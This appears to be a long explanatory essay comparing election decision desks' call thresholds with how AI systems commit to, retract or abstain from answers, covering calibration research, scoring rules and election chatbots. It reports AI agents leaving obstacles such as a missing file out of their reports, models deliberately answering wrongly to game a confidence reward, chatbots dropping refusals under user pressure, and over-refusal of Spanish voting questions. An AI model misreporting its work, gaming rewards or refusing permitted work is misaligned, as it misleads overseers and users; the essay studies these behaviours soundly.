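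These studies mostly used invented stories, whereas in an election officials eventually certify a winner. Until then, the danger is greater when a desk withdraws a call without naming a new winner. The desk can still give people something to replace the old belief with if it explains what went wrong, as in "We expected 30 percent of ballots to arrive late, and it was 40," instead of only saying that it is withdrawing the call.

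Withdrawing a call is less valuable when some people go on believing it, but not by enough to justify staying silent. If a withdrawal undoes only half the harm of a wrong call and itself does 5*B* of harm, the desk should withdraw when its confidence drops below 94 percent, instead of 97 percent.

### Language models that keep a wrong answer

An AI system also has to decide when to take back an answer. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) tested whether language models retract wrong answers without being prompted. The researchers asked questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and collected wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. They kept only the answers that a model could recognise as wrong when asked a separate question, such as where Clinton was born. They then put the wrong answer back into the model's response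 and let the model continue writing.

The three small models had the relevant facts but rarely used them to correct their wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B withdrew 26 percent of its wrong answers to questions of this type, Olmo 2 7B 13 percent, and Qwen 2.5 7B 11 percent. On questions about the children of little-known parents, the rates were between 1.5 and 15 percent.

Yang and Jia traced this to an internal signal that roughly tracks whether a model is treating its answer as true at that moment. The signal predicted retractions better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The models retracted more than 70 percent of all their answers, including correct ones, when the researchers pushed the signal toward "false", and almost none when they pushed it toward "true".

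Part of the problem was that Llama ended its response immediately after the answer in 74 percent of cases. When the researchers added "is" after the answer, so that Llama had to write more about the person, it retracted 57 percent of its wrong answers instead of 26 percent. This change didn't help with the questions about parents.

Training helped more. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of correct retractions, it took back 85 percent of its wrong answers to the first type of question. But the published figures imply that it also took back about 24 percent of its correct answers, up from 3 percent, so a model that retracts more often isn't necessarily better at distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones.

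Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and often change course partway through. The leading assistants of 2026 work this way, so the low rates probably don't apply to them directly. Catching a mistake before the user sees it is also more like an analyst talking a colleague out of a call than like a retraction.

### Language models that drop a right answer

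Models can also give up an answer too easily. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They recorded its confidence, then told it the answer and accuracy of another model, which they had invented so that they could make it agree or disagree with Gemma. For each of 2,000 questions, they either showed Gemma its first answer or hid it when Gemma made its final choice.

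Showing Gemma its own answer made the model less likely to change it. Gemma changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5 percent when it was hidden. With opposing advice, the rates were 39.2 percent when visible and 85.0 percent when hidden. When the answer was visible and there was no advice, Gemma never changed it, and its confidence was 21 percentage points too high on average. With the answer hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right.

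Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. An ideal reasoner who is 90 percent sure, and who hears the opposite from an adviser who is right 60 percent of the time, should still be 86 percent sure. It should switch only if the adviser is more reliable than its own confidence. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched far more readily:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
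|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% confidence | 77% confidence |
| 60% | 60% confidence | 92% confidence |
| 70% | 70% confidence | 96% confidence |

The top row is the closest to a mere objection. An adviser with 50 percent accuracy on a two-way question is no better than a coin toss, so its disagreement contains no information. Gemma still usually dropped answers that it had been 70 percent sure of. Overall, it lowered its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have after opposing advice, but responded almost correctly to supporting advice.

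In an ordinary chat the earlier answer is visible, so both biases operate at once. In the experiment they partly cancelled out, leaving Gemma about 9 points overconfident after opposing advice. But that is an average, and a particular user may still get a response that is too stubborn or too pliable. Kumaran and colleagues found the same attachment to visible answers in GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model. All these models are now old, and the experiment's advice came with a stated accuracy, which is more formal than a user typing "that's wrong".

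### Only evidence should move an answer

AP's rule that only facts about the count matter would forbid both failures. A model that knows where Clinton was born has evidence for withdrawing its answer, while a model that hears disagreement from someone who answers by coin toss has none. AP itself came closer to the first failure in California, where it kept a call that the returns no longer supported.

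The experiments suggest that newsrooms and AI developers could both have someone judge the evidence again without seeing the earlier conclusion. A desk could give the latest returns to an analyst who doesn't know whether it has called the race. A developer could have a second copy of a model answer the question afresh. But Gemma was most easily swayed when its earlier answer was hidden, so the reviewer should see any new facts but not the bare objection. Suppose an assistant has told a user that their stiff neck is only muscle strain. If the user replies "are you sure?", the reviewer has no new facts to consider, but if the user adds that they also have a fever, the assistant should reconsider.

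That works only while the conversation lasts. AP can alert its customers and publish a story three weeks after a bad call, but a chat system often can't contact someone who has left. The person with the stiff neck may develop a fever the next morning and never mention it, or may already have passed the answer on to a relative. The assistant can prepare for this by saying in its original answer what would make it withdraw the conclusion. For example, it could say that the cause is probably muscle strain, but that if a fever or rash appears, the person should disregard that and get medical help immediately.

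## Do AI systems reach conclusions too early?

An assistant that asked about fever before diagnosing the cause of a stiff neck would be less likely to have to withdraw its answer later. Whether AI systems wait for such facts depends heavily on the situation. Chat assistants often answer without them, while a medical system that Microsoft designed to gather evidence does much better.

An early answer can still be right, as Fox's and AP's 2020 calls in Arizona were. Most tests of AI systems score only whether the final answer is correct, so they count lucky guesses as successes and may understate how often systems answer too early.

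### When the facts arrive one message at a time

People rarely give an assistant everything it needs in their first message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how 15 language models handle this. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing a Python function or solving a school maths problem, and split each into pieces. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

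In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to make 60. In the divided version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before he is ready, which nobody could answer from that message alone.

The models' scores fell by an average of 39 percent when the facts arrived in pieces. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, got these scores on the four tasks with right or wrong answers:

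| Task | Original instruction | All the pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| Writing database queries | 97.3% | 94.9% | 43.8% |
| Giving commands to other software | 97.8% | 98.1% | 36.3% |
| School maths | 90.2% | 89.3% | 64.3% |

The middle column shows that splitting the instructions into pieces did little harm by itself. Gemini could do the tasks when given all the pieces together.

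The experiment's rules also favored early guesses. A conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, and after a wrong one the model could try again when the next piece of information arrived. If guessing too soon had been the only fault, the models should have recovered by the last message, but they often didn't. Laban and colleagues found that models filled the gaps with assumptions, proposed a complete solution, and then kept relying on it when the user supplied facts that didn't fit.

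A second experiment supports this explanation. At the end of the divided conversation, the simulated user repeated all the facts in a single list. On four of the tasks, this raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 59.1 to 76.6 percent. But GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent when it got the same list at the start of a fresh conversation. It had the same facts both times, so the 14-point difference must come from the earlier messages, which included its own failed attempts. Similarly, in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma tended to keep its first answer when it could see that answer.

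The results also varied a lot between attempts. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared a good run (the 90th percentile) with a bad one (the 10th). In divided conversations, the gap averaged about 50 points for the same task and facts. Good runs scored only 16 percent lower than they did with complete instructions, so most of the decline came from bad runs. A user sees only one run and can't tell whether it is good or bad.

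The two reasoning models in the test, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

The experiment exaggerates how gradually people give information, since few real users reveal only one fact per message. But GPT-4o and a smaller version of it still did worse when an instruction came in just two pieces than when it came all at once. In another respect the experiment was easier than real use, because the simulated user always eventually supplied everything the model needed, and a real user may not.

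Two studies suggest that the models already had the necessary ability. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes their failures to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to close this gap. One copy of a model saw the whole task at once, and a second copy saw it in pieces and learned to match the first. When given tasks in pieces, the trained models reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance.

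The training didn't involve a stronger model, so it can't have worked by passing on a stronger model's knowledge. The models may have learned to wait, or they may only have become better at revising a bad first answer. They were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that even frontier models still had the problem.

### When the question has no answer

In the multi-turn study, the models always received the missing facts eventually. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when they never do. It gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. The right response to these was to abstain, or at least not to give a definite answer.

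Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24 percent worse at it on average, even in maths and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. This is probably because the practice problems all have answers, so the training never rewards a model for identifying a problem that can't be solved.

However, reasoning models sometimes detect that a problem is unsolvable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that their internal states differ between solvable and unsolvable problems, but that the models often fail to abstain when a problem is unsolvable.

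The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the 24 percent figure may not describe the assistants of late 2026. But those assistants are also reasoning models, and if scale helped little in 2025, greater ability alone has probably not solved the problem since.

### When the system can go and get the evidence

A doctor can ask another question or order a test before making a diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of an AI system, MAI-DxO, that can do the same. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, starting with limited information and requesting the rest. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical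 emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier version and how it decides to stop. The software makes a language model play five doctors on a panel:

- One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, with a probability for each, and updates it after every finding.
- One chooses the tests that would best separate the leading possibilities.
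- One argues against the favourite and looks for evidence that would disprove it.
- One objects to expensive tests that would add little.
- One checks the others' work for mistakes.

After each round the panel can ask a question, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, but it should commit only when its certainty passes a threshold. The panel very closely resembles a decision desk, and its third doctor has the job that Achen did unofficially at ABC in 2000.

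If a system is well calibrated and commits only when it is at least 95 percent certain, at least 95 percent of its diagnoses should be right. MAI-DxO got 83 percent right on the hard cases. Either its threshold was below 95 percent, or it was overconfident, or it sometimes ran out of useful tests and had to give its best guess. The results don't show which, and each would need a different remedy.

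Stopping later costs money. In the 2025 study, MAI-DxO reached 79.9 percent accuracy at an average simulated medical cost of $2,397 per case, and 85.5 percent at $7,184. The extra evidence cost about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis, which may be worthwhile for a dangerous disease but not for a minor one.

The choice of evidence matters as well as the amount. OpenAI's o3, working without the panel, spent $7,850 per case and was right 78.6 percent of the time. The cheaper version of MAI-DxO spent less than a third as much and was slightly more accurate. The panel's main advantage at that lower budget was choosing better tests, and o3's problem can't have been that it stopped too soon.

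The comparison with physicians is less reliable than the comparison between systems. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that the earlier version was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians, but those physicians were not allowed to use reference materials. The 2026 study is fairer, and the gap on the hard cases is a little over two to one. These are also cases that a journal chose to publish, and they all have a diagnosis to find. A clinic sees many people with stiff necks who have nothing seriously wrong, so a system used there also has to stop testing healthy people at the right point.

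### When the system decides that its work is finished

An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, reaches a conclusion whenever it reports that the task is done. The research group Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models each averaged 65 percent when graded by the standards Epoch applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026).

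Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

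The second habit helps explain the first. An analyst who thinks a draft is excellent has no reason to write another, so telling a model to keep going until the work is good won't help much if it already rates the work as good. Epoch's tasks come from one organisation, and grading them by hand limits how many Epoch can run, but they include the kind of judgement that most benchmarks leave out.

Sometimes a model has clear evidence that something went wrong but leaves it out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two of its tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The new models improved on another measure, taking fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

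An obstacle left out of a report can do more harm than an obvious failure. In 2000, ABC thought the VNS models were checking their totals against AP's, so it had no reason to check them itself. Someone who receives a finished analysis will likewise assume the system found all the files.

### Naming winners on election night

In 2024 the main assistants handled election results very differently. Perplexity, an AI search company, showed live maps with data from AP and from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies voting information. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini declined to answer, according to Slashdot's *The Other Election Night Winner*. OpenAI reported in *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections* that on election day and the day after, about two million ChatGPT responses directed people to news sources such as AP and Reuters.

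On election night, the news site TechCrunch asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, about several contested states. Grok answered that Donald Trump had won Ohio and North Carolina while officials were still counting votes. Inside Telecom's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Spreads US Election Results Misinformation* calls these answers incorrect. Trump later won both states, so Grok's mistake was naming a winner too early and on poor evidence. Grok cited web searches and social media posts, and Inside Telecom suggests that it may have used results from earlier elections. Trump also won both states in 2016 and 2020, so an article from either year would have led Grok to the same answer, and the outcome doesn't show that its method was sound.

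An AI system that refuses to discuss election results avoids this mistake, but it treats a lopsided state like Wyoming the same as a close one like Georgia. By midnight a decision desk has called dozens of races with good reason, and a system that won't repeat those calls withholds settled results along with doubtful ones. Repeating AP's calls and attributing them to AP would be more useful and hardly riskier.

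There is much less public evidence about how assistants handled the night of the 2026 midterms. The best evidence from that campaign is a test of seven chatbots and AI search services commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The test included questions about who would win, and all seven services commonly cited prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi when asked who was ahead, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's report on the test.

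An assistant can reasonably answer that question with a market price before an election, if it explains what the price is. On election night, a market price is a poor substitute for a decision desk's call. In 2018 the betting odds followed FiveThirtyEight's faulty live forecast, so an assistant that quoted both would have presented one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

OpenAI's agreement with AP should give ChatGPT a much better source than social media posts. If ChatGPT also repeats AP's declarations of winners, AP decides when to call each race. Otherwise, ChatGPT has to estimate the outstanding vote itself.

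### Errors about voting rules

The NPR report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) was mostly about mistakes that come from using bad or outdated sources. These differ from early conclusions because the correct answer, such as a registration deadline, is already fixed when someone asks.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the nonprofit's researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers about 63 competitive races. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have caused someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one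 in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used a developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared the answers from that interface with Claude's answers on the web and found them similar.

Other tests give very different error rates. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In Gardner's figures, 5.1 percent of all answers contained a clear factual error. The tests used different questions, chatbots and definitions of an error, so neither number is a general error rate for AI on elections.

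Access to better data doesn't help if the assistant relies on other sources. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every American county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships to supply reliable election information, but the chatbots often relied on websites with errors, some of which looked AI-generated. ChatGPT could similarly rely on a results page with errors even when it has access to AP's count.

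Some companies have responded by answering less. After Grok gave false ballot deadlines in 2024 and five states complained, it began sending users to Vote.gov, Fortune (2024) reports. Google's AI search began replacing many written answers with lists of links around February 2026, especially on elections, according to States United's *AI and Elections*. These changes reduce errors, but they don't make an assistant better at judging which answers are doubtful. In Gardner's test, 32 percent of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. Deadlines are equally certain in both languages, so the difference must have come from something other than the evidence.

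An assistant can also name the wrong winner after the result is final. Holyrood's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot falsely claims Trump won* reports that in 2025 Grok told a user it believed Trump had won the 2020 election. States had certified Biden's win five years earlier, so waiting for more votes would not have prevented the error.

### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

When researchers ask a model how sure it is, the number is usually too high.

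In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on several thousand short factual questions. Every model they tested overstated its confidence, although larger models did so less. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and found that how often an answer came back predicted its accuracy better than the model's stated confidence did. For o1-preview, answers that came back 80 percent of the time were right roughly 80 percent of the time.

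The results looked far worse in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), which tested models on extremely hard academic questions. The typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy was more than 70 percentage points. This gap overstates the general problem, because the researchers kept only questions that leading models got wrong. A decision desk would also look badly calibrated if outsiders judged it only on its mistakes.

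A smaller gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a newer model is better at judging its own answers. Suppose a model reports 95 percent confidence in every answer but gets only 8 percent right, a gap of 87 points. If a later version gets 75 percent right and still reports 95 percent confidence every time, the gap falls to 20 points, but its confidence still doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

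To judge whether AI systems reach conclusions too early, it is useful to look at what they do when they don't know the answer. In November 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that lets models decline to answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model at the time, answering a little over half the questions correctly. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer 88 percent of the time and seldom declined.

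All these models are at least a year old, and the leading models of late 2026 can answer many more questions correctly. It is less clear whether they have also become better at identifying questions they can't answer. None of these tests comes close to checking a 99.5 percent threshold.

### Which systems know that the evidence is thin?

A system that recognises a gap in its evidence and answers anyway needs a different remedy from one that doesn't recognise the gap. The first could follow a rule about when to answer, but the second would be falsely confident that it had met the rule, as the desks were in Florida when the screen showed a score of 3.2.

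The omitted obstacles look like the first kind of failure. The model had run into the missing file, and extra instructions made it mention such obstacles more often. Unsolvable problems belong here too, at least for the reasoning models whose internal states differed between solvable and unsolvable problems. Those models contain the information, but "know" may be too strong a word, since a model can't necessarily use a signal that researchers can detect inside it.

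Refusals that give way under pressure are similar. NPR's reporter asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for, and all five declined at first. Bot Mutiny reports that the reporter got around most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, all but Gemini had produced a list, though nothing about the candidates had changed. In 2000, newspaper editors on deadline made the same argument to AP's staff, who did not give in.

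Most of the election errors look like the second kind. An assistant that gives last year's deadline probably has no sign that the page is out of date, and Grok seems to have mistaken posts about Ohio for a result. Epoch's models also belong here, because a system that prefers its own first draft to better work can't tell that it should continue. Many of MAI-DxO's wrong diagnoses may belong here too, if it made them with high certainty.

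The multi-turn failures don't fit clearly into either group. Laban and colleagues recorded what the models wrote, not their internal states, so nobody can tell whether a model that answered the first message had detected that facts were missing. By the last message, the model had all the information it needed but was still working from its earlier answer. A rule that only made it wait for enough evidence would not have corrected that.

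## How could a call threshold be built into an AI system?

Most tests of language models reward guessing. A correct answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a model that is only 10 percent sure still does better on average by answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently after training meant to stop it, because developers choose and tune models by their test scores. Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper examines, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

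In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost all of them and got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini declined most of them and got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many mistakes. When the researchers told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower score had come from declining to guess.

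### Scoring against a stated target

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is greater than *t*. This is the decision desk's formula for weighing wrong calls against correct ones, with the benefit of a correct call set at 1. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) At 0.995, the desks' call threshold, the penalty is 199, which implies that a wrong call does 199 times as much harm as a correct call does good.

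Suppose a system faces 1,000 questions. It is 99.8 percent sure of its answer to 600 of them, 90 percent sure on 250 and 60 percent sure on 150, and these figures are accurate. Its expected score depends on where it stops answering:

| Questions it answers | No penalty | *t* = 0.75 (penalty 3) | *t* = 0.995 (penalty 199) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 600 at 99.8% | 599 | 595 | **360** |
| Those and the 250 at 90% | 824 | **745** | −4,390 |
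| All 1,000 | **914** | 655 | −16,240 |

At *t* = 0.995, each of the 600 safest questions is worth 0.998 − 0.002 × 199, or 0.6 points, for a total of 360. Answering a question at 90 percent would lose 19 points. At *t* = 0.75, each question at 90 percent gains 0.6 points, so the system should answer those too but still decline the ones at 60 percent.

The strict target leaves very little room for overconfidence. If the system is right on 99 percent of the 600 questions instead of 99.8 percent, it loses 600 points instead of gaining 360. Three wrong answers cancel the points from the other 597. Even a perfectly calibrated system would have about a 3 percent chance of making four or more mistakes and finishing below zero.

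The system needs to be given the target as well as scored against it. One model can then do best at every target level by adjusting how often it answers, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. A test can check for this without asking the model for a confidence figure. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will score best on one test and a bold model on another, and developers may argue about which penalty is fair.

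### Does it help to tell a model the threshold?

The 2026 study tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models of the time. They abstained more often as the target rose, as they should. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Smaller models hardly responded to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At *t* = 0.75, they abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91 percent. The models were responding to the offered phrase rather than the threshold, since raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 with that line in place changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

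Moon also trained one of the models to follow thresholds. At a target of 0.75, which the model hadn't seen in training, it answered about 1 percent of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93 percent. A developer could easily add such a line for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

A model may also have a threshold that nobody chose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, when given no threshold, was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was about 77 percent. That threshold could suit a quiz but would be much too low for calling an election.

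### Training a model to state its confidence

Any threshold needs a trustworthy probability to compare with it. Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, which gives a model no reason to report its doubts. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence too, and changed the reward to

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade probabilities.

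Suppose the model's best answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. If it reports 100 percent confidence, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.20. If it reports 60 percent, it scores 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36. Reporting any other figure gives a lower average. The average score for an honest report is the square of the true probability, so the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

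Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that came with several paragraphs of text. In two thirds of the cases, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. With the new reward, the gap was 3 points and accuracy was almost the same (62.1 percent, compared with 63.0). On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the new reward reduced the gap from 46 points to 21, which is still too large for a strict threshold.

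If a developer doubles the weight on the confidence term, a model with less than a 50 percent chance of being right can get a higher reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. With the doubled term, a small model's accuracy on the hardest reading questions fell from 21 percent to under 10 percent. On one set of maths problems it fell to almost zero, compared with between 39 and 53 percent after ordinary training. The model gave up on questions it could have answered as well as on doubtful ones, where giving up may be sensible.

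Even the correct weighting does little to discourage small errors near certainty. If a model gives 99.8 percent confidence when it is right 99 percent of the time, the Brier term lowers its score by 0.000064 points per question. At *t* = 0.995, the same mistake leads it to answer questions on which it loses an average of one point each. Tan and colleagues prove that sound rewards of this kind are equivalent to adding up Kalai's scoring rule over many thresholds. In Damani's version, a threshold of 99.5 percent gets a hundredth of the weight of one at 50 percent.

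A developer could choose a reward that penalizes mistakes near certainty more heavily. One that Tan and colleagues tested would deduct about 0.008 points for the same mistake, more than 100 times as much. It didn't reduce accuracy much on most of their datasets, but on the easiest of those maths problems accuracy was 33 percent, compared with 53 percent after ordinary training.

Another obstacle is that models tend to state the same few confidence values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that this persists even after calibration training, and that right and wrong answers share the same values. Training can't easily fix this, because the model learns only from the confidence values it happens to produce, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If a model only states 90, 95 or 100 percent, a developer can't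 use those values to separate answers that are 99 percent likely to be correct from those that are 99.8 percent likely.

### Putting the threshold outside the model

A decision desk doesn't let its statistical model announce the winner. A developer can similarly let the model propose an answer and have separate software decide whether to release it. Researchers call this selective answering. Moon's version has four steps:

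1. Tell the model to answer every question.
2. Show it the answer in a fresh chat, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability it gives to "yes".
3. Use questions with known answers to convert that probability into a realistic one. If answers that scored 95 percent were right only 70 percent of the time, treat 95 as 70.
4. Release the answer only if the converted figure is above *t*.

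This approach responded properly to the target, unlike the instruction in the prompt. At *t* = 0.5, the small models answered 46 percent of questions and got 71 percent of those right. At 0.75, they answered 17 percent and got 82 percent of those right, and at 0.9, they answered 4 percent and got 89 percent of those right.

Those results came from working out the conversion and testing it on the same kind of question. Moon then worked out the conversion on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another that covered both popular and obscure subjects. At *t* = 0.75, the system answered 29 percent of the new questions and scored worse than if it had answered none. When Moon swapped the two sets, the system was too cautious. A developer who doesn't know what users will ask can't tell in advance which of these errors to expect.

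Software can also read the model's internal state instead of asking it a question. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open models just before they produced the first word of a reply. It compared each model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an admission of ignorance. This comparison separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but the models still leaned toward answering 27 percent of the unanswerable ones. Parts of the network that promoted answering acted early, while those that promoted abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the lean toward answering.

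A small add-on program that read those parts chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own leaning did. It also cut the number of answerable questions that the model wrongly declined by more than half, so the gain didn't come from refusing everything. The method suits failures where the model already contains a sign that something is missing. It needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial system usually don't have.

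### Filtering an answer claim by claim

A long answer may contain nine true statements and one false one, and withholding all of it wastes the nine. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted conformal prediction, the method behind the Washington Post's election ranges, to make answers less specific until they are probably correct. One way to do this is to delete doubtful claims:

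1. Split each answer into separate claims and give each claim a confidence score.
2. Have people check the claims in a set of test answers. For each answer, record the score of its most confident false claim, since a cutoff has to be above that to remove every error.
3. Rank these scores and choose a cutoff high enough for, say, 90 percent of the answers.
4. In a new answer, delete every claim that doesn't score above the cutoff.

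If the new question is of the same kind as the test questions, there is at least a 90 percent chance that everything left is true. Mohri and Hashimoto achieved guarantees of 80 to 90 percent while keeping most of the original text.

A 99.5 percent guarantee is much harder to use. It needs at least 199 checked answers, and with exactly 199 the cutoff has to be the highest score in the set. One false claim that the model rated almost certain would then make the filter delete nearly everything from later answers. Checking more answers would make the cutoff depend less on any one of them, but people have to do the checking.

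The guarantee also holds only on average, so a filter could be right 90 percent of the time overall while doing very well on geography and badly on medicine. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) developed a version whose guarantee can hold within chosen groups of questions and can be weaker for some questions than others. A weaker guarantee lets the filter keep more of a difficult answer, provided the system tells the user that the guarantee is weaker.

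*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) later extended conformal methods to partial chains of reasoning, and *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) extended them to sets of possible answers. For the person with a headache and a stiff neck, a set such as "muscle strain or meningitis" would be more useful than a filtered answer, which might be true but unhelpful, such as "a stiff neck can have several causes". The set shows which possibilities the next question has to separate, but neither method supplies that question, such as whether the person has a fever.

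### When should an agent stop looking?

An agent that can search for documents or order tests has a third option besides answering and abstaining. Whether more evidence is worth its cost depends on the threshold. Suppose an agent is 98 percent sure of an answer, and looking up one more document would settle the matter:

| | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.92 | −3.00 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |
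| Look it up, then answer only if the document confirms it | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Most the agent should pay to look it up | 0.06 | 0.98 |

The same document is about 16 times as valuable at the stricter target. A developer who raises the threshold without letting the agent gather more evidence will mostly get more abstentions.

The agent also needs to be allowed to abstain, as a desk does when it says a race is too close to call. If it has to answer when its useful tests run out, it may have to announce a conclusion that hasn't met its threshold. A better rule would have it stop and abstain once no practical test could raise its confidence above *t*, and say what further evidence could.

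An agent that checks its confidence after every step has the same problem as a decision desk that checks a race after every batch of votes, because each check is another chance to cross the threshold by luck. Developers should therefore test how accurate the agent is when it crosses the threshold and stops. The agent can also count the same evidence several times. If ten web pages copy one press release, it may raise its confidence ten times.

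### What the confidence score leaves out

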